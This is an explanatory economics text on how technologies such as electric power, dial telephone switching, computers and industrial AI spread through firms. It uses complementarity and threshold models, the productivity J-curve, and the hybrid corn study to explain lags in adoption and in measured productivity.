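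Other innovations arrived in the same years. Henry Ford's moving assembly line had matured at his Highland Park plant just before the war, and Ford openly explained the system to other manufacturers. Firms were also mechanising materials handling. Both changes worked better in a factory without overhead shafts, but neither was simply a result of electric power. Because electrification and these other changes happened together in one country, American data for a single decade cannot show how much each contributed.

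### Britain as a comparison

British manufacturing had a later and smaller productivity surge than American manufacturing. TFP growth rose from 0.6% a year between 1873 and 1913 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. Output per unit of capital rose in every industry group, as it did in nearly all the American ones. Britain began with many small electricity suppliers, and Parliament did not establish the Central Electricity Board until 1926. The board built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933, and manufacturing productivity grew faster after 1929 than in the five years before.

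David and Wright conclude that a follower can electrify faster than a pioneer because it can copy a mature system without repeating the early mistakes. They write that electric power had spread about as far in British manufacturing as in American by the end of the 1930s.

Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) dispute this in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* They measured factory electricity consumption per worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. For much of the interwar period, American consumption was about three times the European level, and in the mid-1930s the other countries had roughly reached the American level of 1920. British manufacturers also paid around 50% more for electricity than American ones.

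These accounts can both be right, because they measure different things. A factory that uses little power of any kind can run entirely on electricity and still consume little of it. British factories caught up in the share of their machinery that ran on electric motors, but they lagged in how intensively they used electricity.

Britain also offers a partial check on the role of wages. Real hourly wages jumped there too between 1913 and 1924, and a national cut in working hours in 1919 raised labour costs further, but productivity responded far less. David and Wright point to schooling as one reason. American employers could recruit from a growing number of high-school graduates, who had shown they could learn new routines, while Britain's apprenticeships were declining and nothing comparable had replaced them. British industry was also losing export markets and suffering from an overvalued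 pound, which makes the comparison less reliable.

### How much of the surge was due to electricity?

According to Damron, growth-accounting estimates, including David's, credit electrification with a quarter to a half of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) in American manufacturing from 1919 to 1929. TFP grew 5.3% a year, so electrification would account for roughly 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points of that.

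The gain Damron measured inside individual mills is much smaller than the surge. On the older figures, manufacturing TFP rose by 76% over the decade. Even if every factory had gained 9% by electrifying during that decade, this would account for less than a sixth of the rise, and about half of factory power was already electric when the decade began. However, cotton mills may have gained less than other factories. Damron also traced 1,140 factories in other industries from 1915 to 1920, and output per worker rose by about a quarter more in those that electrified, although some of that may reflect extra capital. Neither estimate covers the advantages of a new factory designed around electric power.

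Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) revised the growth figures in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*. They covered more of the economy than earlier work and took fuller account of rising education, which had made each hour of work more productive. The 2017 version of their paper put TFP growth in the American private economy at 1.3% a year between 1899 and 1941, compared with an earlier estimate of 1.7%. It attributed just under 40% of this growth to four groups of "great inventions" combined: electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and communications and entertainment.

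They also looked for spillovers, productivity gains that electricity brought to the industries using it beyond the return on the equipment those industries bought. They tested whether TFP growth sped up more in the manufacturing industries that added the most motor power per hour of work. They concluded that spillovers from inventions such as electricity did not drive American growth, and gave more credit to the ease with which new firms and methods could displace old ones.

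This does not necessarily contradict the larger estimates for manufacturing, which made up only about a quarter of the private economy. Comparing industries can also overstate electricity's contribution, because those that built many new plants in the 1920s acquired motors, conveyors and better-chosen workers together. It can understate the contribution too, because a gain shared equally by every industry would not show up in the comparison. Bakker and colleagues advise caution about their own estimates of spillovers.

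Evidence from other countries gives little support to the idea that a general-purpose technology will sooner or later bring a productivity surge wherever it spreads. Ristuccia and Solomou found no consistent rise in productivity growth as electricity spread through the five countries they studied. Across 108 British industries from 1930 to 1935, they found at best a moderate link between electricity use and labour productivity, and on many measures a weak one. Those few years of depression and recovery are, however, a poor test of slow changes in factory design. Their earlier paper, *Electricity Diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, found that labour productivity sped up between the wars in the United States, Britain and Japan, in line with the spread of electricity, but not in Germany.

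### The warning about analogies

People often use the history of the electric motor as a timetable for later technologies. David and Wright's figures encourage this. By the late 1980s, computers had spread through the American economy about as far as electric power had through American factories at the start of the century. The growth of computers' share of equipment also almost exactly matched the growth of factory motors between 1899 and 1914.

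But David and Wright warned in 1999 that such matches are more likely to be coincidences than signs of a shared mechanism. They thought people could legitimately use the history to argue that it was too early to be disappointed in computers. They did not think people could use it to conclude that a productivity surge had to follow, or to predict how fast computers would spread or what shape the curve would take, because these depended on decisions that firms and governments had yet to make.

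## Why can one missing piece hold up a whole system?

Factories got most of the gains from electric motors only after their owners also rearranged the machines. When two changes depend on each other strongly enough, making only one of them loses money. A firm may then have good reason to change nothing for years and later to change everything at once.

### Changes that pay only together

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out this logic in 1990, when manufacturers were moving from mass production to flexible factories that made many products. In the simplest case, a firm can make two changes, A and B. They are complements if:

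profit with both − profit with B only ≥ profit with A only − profit with neither

In other words, A adds at least as much to profit when B is already in place as when it is not. Rearranging the terms shows that the same holds for B. If every pair of choices has this property, economists call the profit function supermodular.

Suppose a factory earns 100 a year by making one product in long runs. It could buy flexible machines at a yearly cost of c, and it could switch to short runs made to order.

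| Choice | Yearly profit |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 100 |
| Flexible machines only | 105 − c |
| Short runs only | 90 |
| Both changes | 140 − c |

When the machines cost 60 a year, making both changes would earn the firm only 80. If the machines cost 41, the changes would earn 99, and the firm still does best to change nothing. At 39, the changes would earn 101, so the firm should buy the machines and switch to short runs at the same time. The machines' price fell gradually and nothing else changed, but the best choice jumped from the old bundle to the new one. Profit barely changes at that point, so the first results may look disappointing.

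A manager who tested one change at a time would draw the wrong conclusion, because each change fails alone even though the two would succeed together. When the machines cost 39, buying them without changing the production runs earns 66, and switching to short runs on the old machines earns 90.

Complementarity doesn't always produce a jump. If flexible machines also paid for themselves in long production runs, the firm would buy them first and reorganise later. *Change and Complementarities in the New Competitive Landscape*, a survey of European firms between 1992 and 1996, found that the benefits of reorganising depended on which changes firms combined. It also found that change was widespread but not revolutionary. High-performing firms innovated more than others, which fits the theory, although well-run firms might have done better regardless of what they changed.

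### The weakest of five steps

Another model shows how one poor step can hide progress everywhere else. The economist Michael Kremer published it in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, output is the product of the quality of each step:

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the product's potential value survives that step. With five steps, the results look like this:

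| Quality of the first four steps | Quality of the fifth | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Engineers who spend years bringing the first four steps close to perfection raise output by only 0.06. Fixing the fifth step then adds 0.76. The earlier work still helped, because without it the same fix would have added only 0.52. But the average quality of the five steps would have been a very misleading measure of progress, because it was already 0.83 when output was 0.19.

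The fifth step matters so much because it has the most room to improve. A 1% improvement in any step raises output by 1%, but the fifth step can become almost five times better, while each of the others can improve by only a tenth.

Under this formula, output rises slowly if the fifth step improves slowly. Adoption can still be abrupt if the new system has to beat an old one. Suppose the existing method yields 0.5. With the other four steps at 0.99, nobody has a reason to switch until the fifth reaches about 0.52, and then everyone with similar costs has a reason to.

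People can also work around a weak step. If a worker can do the fifth step at a quality of 0.9 while machines do the rest, output is 0.86 right away. Such a bottleneck delays full automation but doesn't necessarily delay the technology's first use.

### The operator's place in AT&T's business

By the early 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and about half its workers were telephone operators. Connecting a call involved several tasks that a machine would have to take over. The operator who answered usually passed the call to a second operator, who rang the other telephone, while the first timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. Early operators also took messages, gave the weather and summoned the police (Price, 2019, *Goodbye, Operator*).

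Feigenbaum and Gross describe connecting calls as an "integral task", one that interacts with most of a firm's other activities. To automate it, AT&T had to rewire its exchanges and sometimes put up new buildings. It also needed new procedures for emergency calls and billing, mechanics to maintain the equipment, and temporary operators to work until the changeover. Spending shifted from wages to equipment, which altered the accounts, and regulators had to approve any change in prices. Subscribers had to learn to dial, and some resented having to do the operator's work.

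Telephone numbers were a less obvious obstacle. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but they couldn't enter a name on a dial that had only numbers. So AT&T put letters beside the digits. Someone who used to ask for "Main 1234" could now dial M-A-I and then 1234. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might not have been feasible without this small invention.

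Their model of an integral task shows why automating it alone may not pay. Each activity combines the integral task with a task of its own. Using a machine for either one cuts the activity's cost by α/2, and doing both in the same way, by hand or by machine, cuts it by β. If the cost before these savings is 1, then:

- doing everything by hand costs 1 − β;
- automating only the integral task costs 1 − α/2;
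- automating everything costs 1 − α − β.

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, automating only the connection of calls would raise running costs from 0.85 to 0.90, so the service would be more expensive even if the equipment were free. Automating everything would cut running costs by almost a quarter, to 0.65, but the firm would have to buy machines for every activity.

This simplifies what AT&T did. The company automated only part of the operators' work and gave much of the rest to clerks and more experienced operators. The other activities had to fit the new equipment, but people could still do them.

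Organisational obstacles can also explain only part of the ninety years, because AT&T installed its first dial telephones only about two years after the machines could match its operators in large cities. However, some of the earlier engineering was work on complements, such as switchboards that linked manual and automatic exchanges, so the two causes are hard to separate.

### Why small towns came last

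Feigenbaum and Gross explain the six decades after 1919 differently, mainly by the size of local markets. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, or just over a billion for 45,000 subscribers. If the cost of manual switching rises with the number of possible connections, the saving from automation rises with roughly the square of the number of subscribers. A town with 10,000 telephones would save about 100 times as much as one with 1,000. Automatic equipment therefore had to become much cheaper or better before it was worth installing in small places.

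Larger cities generally changed over first, which fits this account. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 31% of those ranked between 101 and 500, and 7% of the rest. More than two-fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas.

The square probably overstates how steeply costs rose, though. In industry figures that Feigenbaum and Gross reproduce, telephone companies had 15.5 employees per million calls in 1902 and 12.0 in 1917. The number of calls more than quadrupled over that period, and AT&T did not yet have any dial exchanges. The employee figures include line workers and clerks and combine many separate towns, so costs may still have risen steeply in the largest cities.

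Small independent companies were nevertheless the first to automate, beginning in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. Price explains that the early automatic equipment also cost more per customer as a network grew, which favoured small exchanges. The Bell companies, AT&T's local subsidiaries, concentrated on cities and promoted personal service by operators as an advantage. Large cities became the best places to use the machines only after engineers had improved them.

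Price attributes AT&T's change of mind mainly to the rise in wages during and after the First World War. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs, their measure of a tight labour market, did not automate earlier. These findings could both be true if rising wages nationwide persuaded AT&T to start automating, and city size determined the order in which it automated cities.

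AT&T's monopoly is another possible cause of the delay, but Feigenbaum and Gross doubt it because regulation rewarded AT&T for investing in equipment and other countries were just as slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. In Australia, the same change took from 1912 to 1991. But the state ran the telephones in both countries, so these comparisons cannot show whether competition would have sped up the change. At least one other manual exchange in the United States outlasted AT&T's last one. Rinehart (2024), in *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, dates the country's last manual exchange to 1991, in a farming town near Fresno, California.

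### Overnight changes in a slow rollout

For most subscribers, the change to dial service happened overnight. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) reports that preparing an exchange usually took two or three years, but the changeover took a few minutes. Workers cut the wires to the switchboards and connected them to the machines. In cities with fewer than 100,000 people, everyone usually switched at once.

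Similar places could change many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. AT&T's national curve was fairly smooth because it combined hundreds of these abrupt local changes. Even a forecaster who knew the national trend exactly could have been wrong by a decade about when Lowell would get dial service.

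Jobs disappeared just as suddenly. After a changeover, the number of young women working as operators in the city fell by 50 to 80%. To find out what happened to existing operators, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to follow women from one census to the next, even when they married and changed their surnames. They compared operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, in cities that did and did not change over.

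Operators in cities that changed over were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Young women who entered the labour market later were no less likely to work than before, because jobs for secretaries and restaurant workers made up for those lost at the switchboard. The census can't show what happened between its ten-year counts. A 1933 government report followed 78 displaced operators and found that 51 had work a year later, many after a period of unemployment and at lower wages.

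Operators also survived nationally because automatic switching had replaced only part of their work. They still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and the network kept growing. Price puts their number at about 342,000 at mid-century. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker thought their decline might be nearly over, because she saw no machine coming that could handle such varied calls. The Bell companies installed their first permanent electronic exchange the following year, and by 1984 only 40,000 operators remained.

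### When other companies own the missing piece

AT&T made its own equipment and owned most of the exchanges, so it could plan many of the complements itself. Most firms depend on others for theirs. When shops began using barcode scanners in the 1970s, they also needed inventory software and needed manufacturers to print codes on packaging. A manufacturer paid for the new labels, but much of the benefit went to the shops. A firm in this position may invest too little or too late, even when the total benefit to all the firms would exceed the cost.

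In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (2016), the strategy researchers Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor argue that how quickly a new technology replaces an old one depends on whether the new technology's complements are ready and how much the old technology, with its own complements, can still improve.

| | Old technology can improve little | Old technology can improve a lot |
|---|---|---|
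| **New technology's complements are ready** | Fast replacement | Long coexistence |
| **Important complements are missing** | Standstill, then fast replacement | Slowest replacement |

One study examined ten technology changes between 1972 and 2009 in lithography, the process that prints circuits onto computer chips. A new machine was of little use until other firms could supply suitable light-sensitive coatings and masks, which carry the circuit pattern.

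When a new technology is missing complements and the old one has little room to improve, the change is long delayed and then abrupt. High-definition televisions, for example, offered little until broadcasters had bought new cameras and changed their transmissions, so ordinary sets looked safer than they were. However, the evidence is ten cases from one industry, which is a small basis for a general rule. A forecaster also has to work out which complement is missing and when someone will supply it.

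### Point solutions and system solutions

In *Power and Prediction* (2022), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb draw a related distinction between point solutions and system solutions in AI. A point solution fits into an existing task without changing the work around it. For example, a bank that already checks card payments for fraud can use a better prediction of which ones are suspicious. A system solution requires the business to be organised in a new way.

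Their example of a system solution is a retailer that sends customers goods before they order them and takes back whatever they don't want. Suppose the retailer earns 10 on each item a customer keeps and loses 5 on each one returned. If customers keep a share p of the items, shipping first is profitable only if 10p exceeds 5(1 − p), so p must be above one-third. Raising the share from 5% to 30% would be a great technical advance, but the retailer would still wait for orders. Raising it from 30% to 40% would justify rebuilding the whole business. If each return cost only 2, the threshold would fall to one-sixth, so cheaper delivery vans could matter as much as better prediction.

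The same technology can be used in both ways, and how it is used affects how long the change takes. When the US Internal Revenue Service began using computers to process tax returns in the 1960s, it also introduced a new system of taxpayer identification, moved work from local branches to central offices, and reviewed its whole organisation.

Rinehart applies the telephone case to AI and expects adoption to depend on how closely a task is tied to the rest of a firm's work. He adds that new technologies often take two or three decades to become established in organisations. The first point is well supported, but the second is weaker as a forecast because it is based on a few slow cases. It also leaves open whether AI can help build its own complements.

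### Technologies that needed few new complements

Antibiotics spread quickly because they fitted an existing system. Doctors already diagnosed infections and prescribed drugs, which pharmacies and hospitals supplied. Vaccines also spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century without a significant change in medical practice. Both had large effects on public health, so a technology can be important without forcing its users to reorganise.

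Large-scale production of penicillin began during the Second World War, about fifteen years after Alexander Fleming discovered the drug in 1928. Chemists first had to purify it, and manufacturers had to learn to grow the mould in large tanks. Production was the missing piece, because doctors needed little else once firms could make enough of the drug.

Feigenbaum and Gross also give automatic washing machines as an example of simple automation, because washing clothes depends little on other household tasks. But a washing machine needs electricity and running water. It was a point solution in a house that already had both, while a family in a farmhouse without them would have needed a power line and a pump first.

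## Why can productivity statistics stay flat while a technology spreads?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Reed College's *Case of the Day* traces the remark to the New York Times Book Review of 12 July. American businesses had been buying computers for three decades by then, but productivity growth had slowed, a mismatch economists call the Solow paradox. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, output per hour grew 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 and only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997.

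One common explanation, listed in Triplett's *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1999), is that computers made up too small a share of GDP and the capital stock to have a noticeable effect. Growth accounting weights each input by its share of income. If computers account for 0.5% of national income and their stock grows 20% a year, they add only 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, which is too little to notice. If their share reaches 2% at the same growth rate, they add 0.4 points. Under this explanation, the effect can appear without people learning anything new or firms reorganising.

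### The computer surge and its end

American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. Computer prices fell by nearly 28% a year from 1995 to 1998, and firms bought far more of them. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) found that computer hardware's contribution to growth rose more than fivefold, to 0.46 percentage points a year.

Information technology (IT) can raise productivity both in the businesses that use it and in the industry that makes it. An insurer that buys computers gives each employee more equipment to work with. A chipmaker that learns to make faster chips from the same resources raises total factor productivity (TFP) within the IT industry itself. The San Francisco Fed (2001) published a breakdown of these two effects by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

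| Source of the rise in labour productivity growth, 1996–99 compared with 1991–95 | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More use of IT equipment and software | 0.45 |
| More efficient production of IT | 0.37 |
| More efficient production of everything else | 0.30 |
| Other | −0.10 |
| Total (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding) | 1.04 |

Using and producing IT thus accounted for almost four-fifths of the acceleration. If reorganised firms were gaining more from their computers than the computers cost, the excess should appear in the third row, which is smaller than either of the first two.

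After 2000, firms cut IT spending and many analysts expected productivity growth to fall, but it rose further for several years. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, found that IT contributed less than before and that faster growth in total factor productivity outside the IT industry more than made up the difference. Some of that faster growth came from cost cutting. The industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains afterwards, and firms can't repeat such savings every year.

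Oliner and colleagues projected trend labour productivity growth of 2.25% a year, with a range from 1.25% to 3.25%. The computer surge had lasted about a decade, and growth from 2005 until the pandemic was about 1.5% a year, near the bottom of that range. Other rich countries slowed too. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk to an Australian workshop, Syverson (2022) counted slowdowns after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries.

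### Investment that nobody counts

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that poor productivity figures and optimism about technology need not conflict. People who forecast companies' future wealth and people who measure past output should disagree most while firms are restructuring. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), the paper behind Syverson's talk, turns this argument into a model.

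One explanation starts with a gap in the national accounts. Statisticians record an investment when a firm buys a machine. But when a firm pays its own staff to redesign a process, train colleagues or clean up data, the accounts mostly record only the wages, even though the results will be useful for years. Economists call these lasting results intangible capital. American statisticians do count software and research as investment, so the gap is mainly in organisation and skills.

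Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of output a year. It moves 10 of them to a redesign project for two years. In year 3 they return to production, and the new process lets the 100 workers make 108 units. The redesign took 20 worker-years, or 20 units of lost output. Once the new process is running, depreciation and the return the firm's owners require come to a quarter of that each year, or 5 units.

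| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that statisticians count | 100 | 90 | 108 |
| Redesign work, valued at cost | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Full output | 100 | 100 | 108 |
| Workers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Yearly cost of the intangible asset | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| True productivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Measured productivity drops 10% and then jumps 20%, while true productivity stays level and then rises by about 3%. The statistics understate productivity at first because they leave out the new asset, and overstate it later because they include the asset's output without counting the asset as an input. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

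The same logic gives a formula for a whole economy. Let s be the share of full output that consists of uncounted investment, u the growth of that investment, and y the growth of counted output. Full output then grows by (1 − s)y + su. On the input side, let c be the share of income that intangible capital earns, h the growth of its stock, and x the growth of ordinary inputs, so that full inputs grow by (1 − c)x + ch. True TFP growth is full output growth minus full input growth, and measured TFP growth is y − x. Subtracting one from the other gives:

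measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = c(h − x) − s(u − y)

Early in a boom, uncounted investment grows much faster than other output, and little intangible capital is in use. If that investment equals 4% of output and grows 28% a year while other output grows 3%, measured productivity growth is one percentage point too low. Later, investment grows only as fast as everything else, but the stock of intangible capital it has built up is still expanding. If that capital has a 5% weight among inputs and grows 12% a year while other inputs grow 2%, measured productivity growth is half a point too high.

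If uncounted investment and the stock it builds grow at the same rate as the rest of the economy, they don't distort measured productivity growth, however large the investment is. Firms that redesign their work at a steady pace therefore can't explain a long stagnation, because the gains at firms already benefiting from redesign offset the uncounted investment at firms still working on it. To hold measured growth down year after year, uncounted investment has to keep taking a larger share of output.

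### Inferring hidden investment from share prices

Company accounts don't show s or u, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer them from stock market values. A company's market value should reflect all its assets, including those that accountants leave out. If, across many firms, each extra dollar of software goes with three extra dollars of market value, the other two dollars may represent training and redesigned processes that the firms built around the software. The researchers apply such ratios to national investment figures to estimate hidden investment, then use that estimate to produce a corrected series for TFP.

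"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that counting intangibles related to computer hardware and software puts the level of American total factor productivity 15.9% above the official measure by the end of 2017. That gap built up over time. If it had grown evenly over thirty years, it would have added about half a percentage point to growth each year.

Estimating intangible capital from market values requires accurate share prices. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a study of whether AI shares are in a bubble, Wang and Chen (2026) explain that when a price exceeds an analyst's estimate of fundamental value, the market may be wrong or the analyst may have left out intangible assets. A single test can't distinguish between these explanations. Small errors in price also cause proportionally larger errors in the estimate of intangibles, which is market value minus ordinary assets. If a firm has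 ordinary assets of 100 and a market value of 160, its implied intangibles are 60. If its shares fall by a quarter, that figure drops to 20, even if its employees' skills and other intangibles haven't changed. Averaging over many firms and years reduces this problem, but it doesn't remove the effect of lasting monopoly profits, which also raise market values and would look like productive capital.

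Oliner and colleagues had earlier inferred intangible investment from firms' IT capital instead of from share prices. Their correction raised productivity growth above the published figures for 1995 to 2000 and lowered it for the years after 2000. Unmeasured investment may therefore have made the surge look smaller than it was, but they estimated that intangible investment was sluggish after 2000, so it is a poor explanation for the slowdown that followed.

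### Industrial AI in American factories

Factory-level data allow a more direct test. McElheran, Yang and colleagues helped the US Census Bureau design questions about AI for a mandatory survey. Their paper *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) analyses the answers of about 28,500 manufacturing plants for 2021. It also follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and tracks their later growth to 2021. The data predate ChatGPT, and the AI was mostly machine vision, prediction of equipment failures, sales forecasting and robots that learn. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of plants used any of it.

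McElheran and colleagues combined the survey answers into an index of AI use. Heavy users looked more productive until the comparison accounted for their size, industry, management and capital. After that, a plant one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33% lower total factor productivity (TFP). Comparing firms with their own past gave a similar result, a loss of about 2% between 2012 and 2017.

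A third method estimated a loss of 44%, but this figure should be treated with caution. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared plants whose managers said a lack of AI expertise had kept them from using it with plants whose managers did not, treating the difference as if it were random. Plants that did not report this barrier scored only 0.083 standard deviations higher on the index, and their labour productivity was about 6% lower. The method divides the second difference by the first, so if anything besides AI contributed to the 6% gap, that error is multiplied by about twelve.

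In a sensible check, expertise made no difference to AI use in small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, and no significant difference to their productivity either. Even so, the 44% figure applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample. The direction of the early effect is much better established than its size.

The later gains are smaller and less certain. Firms one standard deviation higher on the index in 2017 increased employment by 0.8% more than others over the next four years, and labour productivity by 0.3% more. These estimates cover only firms that survived to 2021, and McElheran and colleagues warn that they are probably still too favourable. The gains also vary widely with firm age. The following figures come from putting different ages into the researchers' equations.

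| Age of firm | Effect of one standard deviation more AI use on productivity, 2012–17 | Extra growth in labour productivity, 2017–21 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 13 years | 0 | +0.7% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | 0 |

Young firms had no dip on these numbers, while a typical 25-year-old firm recovered about a sixth of its loss in four years and a 50-year-old firm recovered none. The two columns use somewhat different measures of productivity, and a single fitted curve is least reliable for the youngest and oldest firms. Faster growth after a fall does not necessarily make up the loss, and McElheran and colleagues could not find the point at which the average adopter came out ahead. Firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets lost less at first than others, but firms that competed on low costs had no such advantage.

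Old plants lost productivity after adopting AI partly because they gave up management practices that had worked. Fewer of them had production workers review performance figures or made sure the workers knew the targets. According to McElheran and colleagues, dropping these practices accounts for roughly half of the loss at plants more than 25 years old. Plants also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff.

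This J-curve differs from the one in the 2021 model, where true productivity never falls and measured productivity dips because the accounts leave out an asset. A factory that has lost a good routine is actually less productive, so the statistics are accurate when they show a decline. Both can happen at once in the same plant, but only the uncounted investment supports the claim that an economy is doing better than its figures show.

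### What would count against a J-curve?

The main objection to the J-curve is that its supporters can use it to explain away any disappointing number. They can treat rising productivity as evidence that the technology works and falling productivity as evidence that firms are investing. In the example of the 100 workers, a redesign that was going to fail would have produced the same figures for the first two years. The theory becomes testable only when its supporters say how much hidden investment there is, who is making it and when it should raise productivity.

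The computer era offers a partial test of the J-curve. After 2000, IT spending fell and measured productivity accelerated, as we would expect if earlier IT investment was yielding benefits. Those benefits should have been largest in the industries that had invested most in IT. But Oliner and colleagues found that industries' IT capital was linked to their productivity gains in the 1990s and not after 2000. This is evidence against the J-curve as an explanation for the later acceleration, though some benefits may have gone to other industries through cheaper or better supplies.

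The comparison to watch for AI is between early adopters and similar firms that waited. If the early adopters are still behind after they finish redesigning their work, and the firms that spent most on training and reorganisation have done no better than the rest, what seemed like a delay in returns looks like a loss. The comparison has to include firms that closed or abandoned AI, because counting only survivors would make almost any investment look good. In large companies, it also has to include plants that did not adopt AI. McElheran and colleagues found signs that these plants gained when others in the same firm used it, so measuring each plant separately could miss some of the return.

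The size of the hidden investment also limits how much growth it can conceal. Uncounted investment must rise by about 5% of output to hide one percentage point of true growth every year for five years, before the investment yields any returns. In an economy of 30 trillion dollars, that is 1.5 trillion dollars a year by the fifth year, equivalent to moving about one worker in twenty from ordinary production to redesign and training. Payrolls, training budgets and consultants' revenues should show a shift that large, even though the national accounts would not record it as investment.

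## Why do adopters wait, and why do they then move together?

McElheran and colleagues found that many early users of industrial AI lost productivity at first. A firm that waits can avoid such losses and may also get a better or cheaper machine. Waiting can therefore be sensible even when a technology already pays for itself.

### When it pays to wait

Suppose a machine costs 100, its price is falling by 20% a year, and it would save a firm 15 a year indefinitely. At an interest rate of 5%, those savings are worth 300 today, so buying now would leave the firm 200 better off. Waiting a year would leave it 10 better off than buying now, because it would give up 15 in savings but earn 5 in interest on the 100 and pay 20 less for the machine.

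*Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David, 2003) gives the general rule that a firm should buy a machine once a year's gain from it covers a year's interest on its price plus that year's fall in the price.

| Year | Price | Gained by waiting another year | Lost by waiting another year | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 15 | Wait |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 15 | Wait |
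| 2 | 64 | 16 | 15 | Wait |
| 3 | 51.2 | 12.8 | 15 | Buy |

If the price stopped falling for good in year 1, the firm would gain only 4 in interest by waiting, so it should buy at once. A slowdown in a technology's progress can therefore speed up its adoption. Prices often fall because manufacturers learn from making and selling more machines, so they may fall slowly if most buyers wait.

This rule assumes that the firm knows future prices and savings. Uncertainty gives it another reason to wait if it can't undo the purchase. Suppose a machine costs 100, the interest rate is 10%, and the machine is equally likely to save 20 a year or 2 a year. The average saving of 11 a year is worth 110, so buying now has an expected gain of 10. If the firm can find out the true figure by watching other users for a year, it can buy only if the saving is 20. That plan has an expected gain of about 45 in today's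 money. The extra 35 is the option value of waiting. If the firm could get a full refund after a year, it would do slightly better to buy at once and find out for itself. Firms can learn from other users only if at least one firm buys first.

### Different adopters, different thresholds

In a threshold model, each firm buys a machine as soon as it is worth the price to that firm, so firms that gain different amounts buy at different times. Suppose the machine's value across firms follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and its price starts at 140 and falls by 10 a year.

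| Year | Price | Share of firms that have bought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 2% |
| 2 | 120 | 16% |
| 4 | 100 | 50% |
| 6 | 80 | 84% |
| 8 | 60 | 98% |

Adoption of a new machine can follow an S-curve even when no firm copies another and all of them know about the machine from the start. This happens when the price falls steadily but passes few firms' break-even points at the beginning and end and many in the middle.

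Similar firms adopt at about the same time. If the standard deviation were 5 instead of 20, the share of firms that have adopted would climb from 2% to 98% in two years rather than eight.

David shows that a threshold model can produce an exact logistic curve. This happens if, for example, the break-even farm size falls at a constant rate λ and farm sizes follow a log-logistic distribution with shape γ, where a higher γ means the farms are more alike. The curve's growth rate is then r = γλ. If the break-even size falls 5% a year and γ is 4, r is 0.2. A steep curve may therefore mean only that the adopters are similar, and a good logistic fit is no evidence that they learned from one another.

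### Hybrid corn

*Hybrid Corn* (1957), by the economist Zvi Griliches, is the best-known early study of these differences. It fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid seed in different parts of the United States and summed up each curve by when it started, how steep it was and where it levelled off.

When farmers in a region began planting hybrid corn depended mostly on seed producers. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and companies went first to areas where they could sell the most seed. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that parts of Iowa planted 10% of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that level until after 1948. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, so the late start there does not show that Southern farmers were slow to adopt.

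Once hybrid seed was available, farmers adopted it faster where it was more profitable. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than older varieties almost everywhere. A 20% gain adds 10 bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only 4 on land that yields 20. In the fastest areas, the hybrid share rose from 12% to 88% in about four years. The same rise took about eight years in areas with half that growth rate. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, the share levelled off at 30 to 60% because hybrids were unprofitable on the poorer land.

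Griliches thought farmers still had to learn about the new seed even where it was profitable. They doubted it, and almost none planted all their corn land with it the first time. Farmers also notice a large difference in yield sooner than a small one, which may be partly why areas where the seed was more profitable adopted it faster.

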